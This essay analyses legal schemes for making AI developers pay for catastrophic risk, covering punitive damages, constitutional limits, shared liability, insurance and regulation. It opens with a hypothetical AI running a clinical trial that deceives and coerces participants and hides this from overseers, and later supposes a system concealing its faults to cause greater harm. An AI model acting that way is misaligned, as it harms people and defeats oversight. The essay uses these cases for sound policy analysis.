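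Weil illustrates the idea with an AI system that runs a clinical trial. The system cannot recruit enough participants honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking a risky drug and hides this from its overseers. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm. If a jury finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2 per cent chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, the expected harm is $2 billion, so each of the hundred participants would receive $20 million in punitive damages.

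This calculation counts the risk only once, which is enough only if a lesser accident is certain to happen. In the opening example, it would add $980 million to the developer's liability for each accident. But the developer would have an accident in only one year in ten, so it would pay an average of $98 million of the missing $980 million each year.

Weil's general formula, in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, can produce the full amount. The punitive damages for one claimant are

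*S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)*

Here *N* is the expected harm for which nobody could collect damages, $980 million in the example. *CP* is the claimant's compensation, and *CT* is the total harm the developer should have expected to cause for which damages could be collected, which is 10 per cent of $100 million, or $10 million. Victims who together suffer $100 million of harm therefore receive $980 million × 100/10, or $9.8 billion. But Weil also suggests estimating *CT* from the harm the system has actually done. *CT* would then be $100 million, and the award would fall to $980 million. The last fraction matters when a system causes several kinds of accident.

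The plan works only if victims win their cases. Today they usually have to identify a reasonable precaution that the developer failed to take, and according to Weil's *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, deciding not to build the system does not count as one. He would make developers strictly liable for systems they cannot predict or control. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he compares this to the existing rule for people who blast with dynamite or keep a tiger.

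Mark Geistfeld, who leads the American Law Institute's project on civil liability for AI, argues in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* (2026) that strict liability could hurt the people it is meant to protect. This happens if it raises their cost of insuring against injury by more than the value of the safety it adds. His warning is strongest for everyday injuries, because when no insurer would cover a catastrophe in full, there is less insurance cost to weigh against the gain in safety.

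### What the Constitution allows

American courts award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, which claimants could seldom prove against an AI developer. Legislatures could drop that requirement, but they cannot repeal the limits on the size of awards, because those come from the US Constitution's guarantee of due process.

In *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Co. v. Campbell* (2003), the U.S. Supreme Court threw out $145 million in punitive damages that had been awarded on top of $1 million in compensation. State Farm had refused to settle claims over a fatal crash that its customer caused, against its own investigator's advice. The Court limited punitive damages to roughly nine times compensation, which could shrink the Moore family's talc award, and said that where compensation is already substantial, the limit may be equal to it. The table applies both limits to the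 example.

| Punitive damages per accident | Ratio to compensation | What the developer expects to pay towards the catastrophe's $1bn yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | $20m |
| $100m | 1 to 1 | $30m |
| $900m | 9 to 1 | $110m |
| $9.8bn | 98 to 1 | $1bn |

The ruling also rejected reasoning close to Weil's. Utah's highest court had defended the award partly by arguing that State Farm would be punished in only one case in 50,000, so it should pay more when it was. The U.S. Supreme Court replied that those odds had little to do with the harm the claimants had suffered.

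Weil's best precedent is *TXO Production Corp. v. Alliance Resources Corp.* (1993). TXO, an oil and gas company, made a bogus claim to drilling rights to cut the royalties it owed. The victims lost $19,000 in legal costs, and the Supreme Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages, 526 times as much. Three justices compared the award with the millions the victims would have lost if the scheme had worked. They quoted a state court's example, in which a jury could reasonably make a man pay thousands of dollars for firing a gun into a crowd, even if he broke only a $10 pair of glasses.

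An AI near miss resembles that shot, except that most of the people at risk would not be parties to the lawsuit. In *Philip Morris USA v. Williams* (2007), the Supreme Court held that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a company for harm to people outside the lawsuit, and that the "potential harm" it may weigh is harm to the plaintiff. A smoker's widow had won $821,000 in compensation and about 97 times as much, $79.5 million, in punitive damages. The Court did not decide whether that award was too large.

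This restriction would remove most of Weil's charge. A $10 trillion catastrophe would cost about $30,000 per American. If the $100 million accident hurt 1,000 people, their share of that cost would be about $30 million. Adding this to their $100 million in compensation and multiplying by nine gives less than $1.2 billion, compared with Weil's $9.8 billion.

Jurors may still treat danger to the public as evidence of how badly the company behaved. Courts also compare punitive damages with the civil penalties for similar conduct, so a statute with heavy penalties for reckless deployment would help justify a larger award. Neither is likely to support punitive damages 98 times as large as compensatory damages when the victims have already received $100 million.

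### Guessing the odds

The award is also only as accurate as the jury's estimate of a risk that never materialised. If jurors put the yearly chance of catastrophe at 0.001 per cent, the punitive damages come to $980 million, but at 0.1 per cent they come to $98 billion.

*How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* proposes using tests of the model to estimate its expected harm. For each way the model might cause a disaster, evaluators would estimate how likely it was to be capable of doing so, and how likely it was to do so if capable. Adding up the expected harm gives a minimum, because nobody can list every way a disaster might happen. Jurors would have to judge the risk as a reasonable developer would have seen it before release, without raising the estimate because an accident later happened.

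Weil responds to the charge of guesswork by arguing that every safety policy, including a regulator's, depends on some estimate of the risk. He also told Filan (2024), in *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, that individual juries can be wrong as long as they aren't biased in one direction, because developers respond to the damages they expect to pay on average.

This holds only if the developer can pay the largest awards. Suppose one jury in 50 awards $490 billion and the others award nothing. The average award is the correct $9.8 billion, but a developer with $200 billion would pay only $4 billion on average. Real awards would probably vary less than this, but whenever some exceed what the developer can pay, overestimates no longer make up for underestimates.

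### Catastrophes without warnings

Under the scheme Weil (2024) proposes in *The limits of liability*, a developer pays nothing extra if no smaller accident happens first. Weil accepts that the scheme would not work for dangers unlikely to produce warnings. He sees no strong reason to expect such dangers, but his own clinical-trial example gives one. A system able to deceive its overseers might hide its faults until it could do far more damage.

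Developers could also make warnings rarer without making catastrophe less likely. Suppose a filter costing $50 million a year cuts the annual chance of the smaller accident from 10 to 1 per cent and leaves the catastrophe as likely as before. The filter costs more than the $9 million of expected harm it prevents each year. But if each accident still costs the developer $9.9 billion, the filter saves the developer about $890 million a year.

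A jury that knew about the filter could correct for it through punitive damages. If the chance of an accident is 1 per cent a year, the jury would have to award $98 billion per accident to collect the missing $980 million, and the filter would then save the developer only $9 million. But if the developer suppresses enough warnings to push the chance of an accident below about 0.5 per cent, the necessary award exceeds the developer's $200 billion, which makes it judgment-proof against the punitive damages too.

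The last fraction in Weil's formula, *EP/EA*, applies when a system causes more than one kind of accident. It compares how closely each kind is linked to catastrophe. If the measures that would halve one kind of accident would also halve the risk of catastrophe, its victims receive more than people hurt by an unrelated fault. In a comment under *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil agrees that developers might otherwise eliminate the accidents that serve as warnings while doing little about the larger danger, and wants juries to give this term heavy weight. Juries would have to estimate how precautions that were not taken would have affected the risk of catastrophe.

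To address developers who expect no warnings or underrate the danger, Weil proposes compulsory insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities. His plan still included this in February 2026, when Harvard College (2026) advertised a talk by him. Insurance would also help with small developers, since one with $1 billion could not pay a $9.8 billion award. But some states, including California and New York, do not let insurers cover punitive damages, so they would have to change their laws.

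### Making rivals share the bill

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that if one of the most advanced AI developers caused a catastrophe it could not fully pay for, the others would have to cover the rest. The proposal borrows from American insurance. When an insurer fails, a state guaranty association pays its policyholders' claims, up to a limit, and charges the surviving insurers.

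If the developer in the example had five rivals that could also pay $200 billion each, victims could collect up to $1.2 trillion. The industry would then expect to pay $120 million of the catastrophe's $1 billion yearly cost, up from $20 million. The public would still bear the other 88 per cent. Weil made a similar point in the comments under *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, where he said he thought sharing liability among several defendants would raise the largest payable harm by less than a factor of ten.

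The developer still expects to lose only $20 million a year, but each of its rivals now expects to lose the same amount because of it, which gives them a reason to put pressure on it. Friedman expects the companies to respond by agreeing on safety practices and outside audits. They would also have a reason to share tools for detecting dangerous behaviour in AI systems. Such tools are hard to profit from today because others can copy them. Large US law firms compete fiercely but already insure one another through jointly owned insurers. AI developers could do the same and give better terms to safer members.

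Each rival would prefer the others to do the work. An inspection that halved the risk of catastrophe would save the five rivals $50 million a year, or $10 million each. If it cost $20 million, none of them would pay for it alone. They would have to agree to split the cost, and competition law restricts agreements between rivals. Friedman thinks courts would allow genuine safety agreements, but suggests an explicit exemption to remove doubt. Rivals who meet to discuss safety could also agree to keep prices up, or set standards that only the present members can afford. An exemption would be safer if it covered only agreements that the developers had filed with a regulator.

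Sharing liability could also make the developer less careful if its rivals start paying too early. If they began to pay once damages passed $50 billion, the developer's expected loss from the catastrophe would fall from $20 million a year to $5 million. The simplest solution is to make the developer spend everything it has before its rivals pay anything. Friedman is reluctant to insist on this, because bankruptcy might destroy valuable safety work or deliver it to a less careful owner. One alternative is to treat the rivals' payments as loans that the developer must repay. Friedman adds that judgment-proof developers are already careless at the public's expense, and that rivals are better placed than the public to object.

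Each rival's share would depend on its riskiness, which a formula would estimate from factors such as computing power, model size and AI revenue. These mostly reflect how big a developer is, so two developers with the same figures would pay the same even if one was far more careful.

A rival could also reduce its share of the payments by keeping its AI business in a subsidiary with few assets, unless the law made the parent company pay. And a catastrophe that turned customers against AI would reduce every developer's wealth just when the payments came due.

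### A few developers, a few disasters

Another approach is to have insurers supervise AI developers. Trout compares two ways of requiring developers to insure. The first would require many companies to carry policies of about $100 million covering many kinds of harm. He expects this to achieve little because insurers would exclude catastrophes if they could, compete on price, and wait to see what claims came in, while the largest developers would insure through companies they own.

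His preferred version covers only the few most advanced developers and only named catastrophes, such as attacks on critical infrastructure or the use of biological weapons. Each developer would need at least $2 billion of cover from a financially strong insurer that it did not own outright. Insurers told him they might sell a few hundred million dollars of such cover, for an annual premium of 6 to 10 per cent of the policy's limit. He expects the market to fail for policies much above $500 million.

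Trout therefore wants the government to encourage developers to form a mutual, an insurer that its policyholders own. If developers refused, the government could force insurance companies to provide the cover jointly at a higher price. American nuclear operators have a mutual, and the insurer that covers their liability employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and adjusts premiums based on what it finds. An AI mutual could borrow engineers from its members, who know far more about their models than any insurance company does.

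Insurance cover of $2 billion is trivial beside a $10 trillion catastrophe, but the premium could matter much more. If the chance of a catastrophe is 0.01 per cent a year, the insurer would expect to pay out only $200,000 a year. A premium of 6 to 10 per cent of the cover would be $120 million to $200 million a year, at least six times the $20 million the developer otherwise expects to lose. Developers would have a strong reason to become safer if the insurer charged safer ones less. If it charged them all the same, as Michigan's state fund did for fuel tanks, the premium would work only as a tax on building advanced AI.

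Experience with cyber insurance suggests a real danger that AI insurers would charge careful and careless companies alike. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff are sceptical of relying on insurers. As Trout summarises their argument, cyber insurers have struggled to price a particular company's technical weaknesses, and set premiums largely by what they can easily check, such as its size and industry. AI insurers would have even less to go on, because the technology is newer and changes faster.

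Trout replies that insurers can also refuse to cover a company until it adopts a precaution. Cyber insurers did this with multi-factor authentication, which makes users prove their identity in a second way, and Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits insurers' worries with making such measures standard. He adds that even crude premiums would slow the growth of dangerous activity by making it more expensive. Both points are fair, but multi-factor authentication was proven before insurers demanded it. Developers have no equivalent yet for making a very capable AI system safe, so an insurer would first have to find out what to demand.

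A mutual would have more reason to pay for that research than competing insurers, whose rivals could copy the results. But the companies it was supposed to discipline would own it. Trout points out that under negligence, courts tend to judge care by what the industry normally does, so a single insurer for the whole industry could save money by keeping standards low. He therefore prefers strict liability. Insurance also depends on some form of liability. Weil and Arnold (2025) told a California policy group that insurance alone would probably not make companies bear the costs they impose, since an insurer has little reason to charge for harm its client would never have to pay for.

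### The state as insurer of last resort

In an earlier paper, *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) proposes that the government cover catastrophic harm from AI and charge developers for the whole risk in advance, through a compulsory fee on each large training run, the process that produces a new model. In the opening example, a fee that covered the whole risk would be $980 million a year. The developer would owe it whether or not a warning accident occurred, and because the fee is not punitive damages, the limits on those would not apply.

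The government would set the fee by surveying experts, including the developers. A scoring method called the Bayesian Truth Serum would reward honest answers. Each expert gives an estimate and predicts what the others will answer, and earns more if their own answer is more common than the group predicted. For example, if 30 per cent of experts call a disaster likely when the group expected only 15 per cent to, that answer scores well. In theory, an expert who expects most of the others to be honest does best by being honest too. Developers would want to understate the danger to lower their fees, so the government could leave out a developer's own answers when calculating that developer's fee.

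The fees would help pay for safety research through a matching scheme that favours projects with many backers. Under the usual formula, a project's total funding is the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions. If one developer gives $4 million, the project gets $4 million. If four developers give $1 million each, it gets $16 million, of which the government supplies $12 million. This rewards research that several developers find useful but each would otherwise leave to the others.

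The survey rewards experts for honest estimates, but those estimates can still be wrong. If they put the yearly chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe anywhere from one in a million to one in a thousand, its expected annual cost ranges from $10 million to $10 billion. Weil doubts that a tax on AI risk would work because, unlike carbon dioxide emissions, the risk added by a developer's decision can't be measured. The fee would also rise with computing power, so a careful developer would save money only if the experts could see its precautions.

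As Trout acknowledges, the government could not compensate anyone after an existential catastrophe either. For that danger, the fee is a tax that is useful because it makes developers more careful.

### The case for rules before the harm

Shavell set out the standard comparison between liability and safety regulation in 1984. Liability works better when companies understand the risks better than regulators do, and it costs less to administer because courts act only after someone is hurt. Regulation works better when companies could not pay for the harm or would probably escape a lawsuit.

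An AI catastrophe meets both conditions for regulation. Suppose the practice in the opening example earns $300 million a year before liability. Under ordinary liability the developer expects to pay $30 million, so it continues and makes $270 million, while society loses $710 million a year. A regulator could forbid the practice without having to collect anything from the developer, and would be right to do so even if the true odds of catastrophe were only a third as high. A ban would also work against a danger that gave no warning.

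Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung argued in 2024 that tort law should mainly fill gaps until governments regulate advanced AI. They doubted that it could deal with very large harms, and worried that courts would move too slowly and that some developers would ignore the risk of liability. Weil replied that no regulator knows which rules would make a very capable system safe. He argued that detailed rules can spread known precautions but give developers little reason to look for better ones, whereas under strict liability a developer saves money by finding a better precaution. He accepted that courts may be too slow, and wanted legislatures to settle the liability rules in advance.

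Weil's argument is strong against rules that tell engineers how to build a model, but weaker against rules that make a developer test a system, report its failures and get permission before releasing it. Those rules let the developer work out how to make the system safe, although someone must still decide which test results are good enough. Reporting would also support Weil's plan, because nobody can sue over a near miss that the developer has kept secret.

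Legislators can combine regulation with liability. Filan records that Weil's main worry about doing so is that judges might read a safety statute as replacing the right to sue. Legislators can prevent this by adding a clause that says it does not. Neither approach works well against a developer that moves abroad and keeps few assets at home. To reach such a developer, Weil's proposal would need a treaty under which countries enforce each other's judgments.

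### The law so far

The main American AI safety laws do not resemble any of these schemes. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed S.B. 1047, which would have made developers liable for some catastrophic harms. The law he signed in September 2025, S.B. 53, requires large developers to report risks and safeguards. As Schwarcz and Wolff note, it does not focus on liability for harm, and it limits financial penalties to $1 million, a thousandth of the catastrophe's expected yearly cost in the example. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, also relies on reporting, and lets the state seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

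People who are harmed by an AI system therefore depend mostly on ordinary tort law. California helped them slightly from January 2026, when a new statute stopped defendants from arguing that the AI had acted autonomously. Users face a further obstacle that injured strangers do not, because software companies disclaim liability in the contracts their customers accept. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* notes that manufacturers of physical products once did the same, until courts stopped enforcing the disclaimers.

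The AI LEAD Act, introduced in 2025 by Senators Durbin and Hawley, would let people sue AI developers under federal product liability rules. Senator Lummis's RISE Act, introduced the same year, would instead protect developers from some lawsuits when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their systems, provided the developers disclose how the systems work. Neither bill had passed Congress by the end of 2025.

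The European Union has gone further on ordinary injuries. Its revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product and makes producers strictly liable for defects. It covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to put it into national law. If technical complexity makes a defect or its effects too hard to prove, a court can presume them once the claimant shows they are likely. The directive also removes member states' option to cap a producer's total liability for identical products.

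In most countries, a producer can still escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. That defence could matter a good deal for a new kind of AI failure. The directive also does not cover purely financial losses, which might be a large part of the damage if an AI system disrupted banks or power grids.

A second measure, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped people suing over careless conduct to obtain evidence and prove causation. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, and Tech Policy Press reports that the European Parliament declined to challenge the decision.

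None of the laws and bills described here requires an AI developer to carry insurance or hold money in reserve for a catastrophe. Even under the European directive, which doesn't cap damages, victims can claim only against the assets the developer has left.
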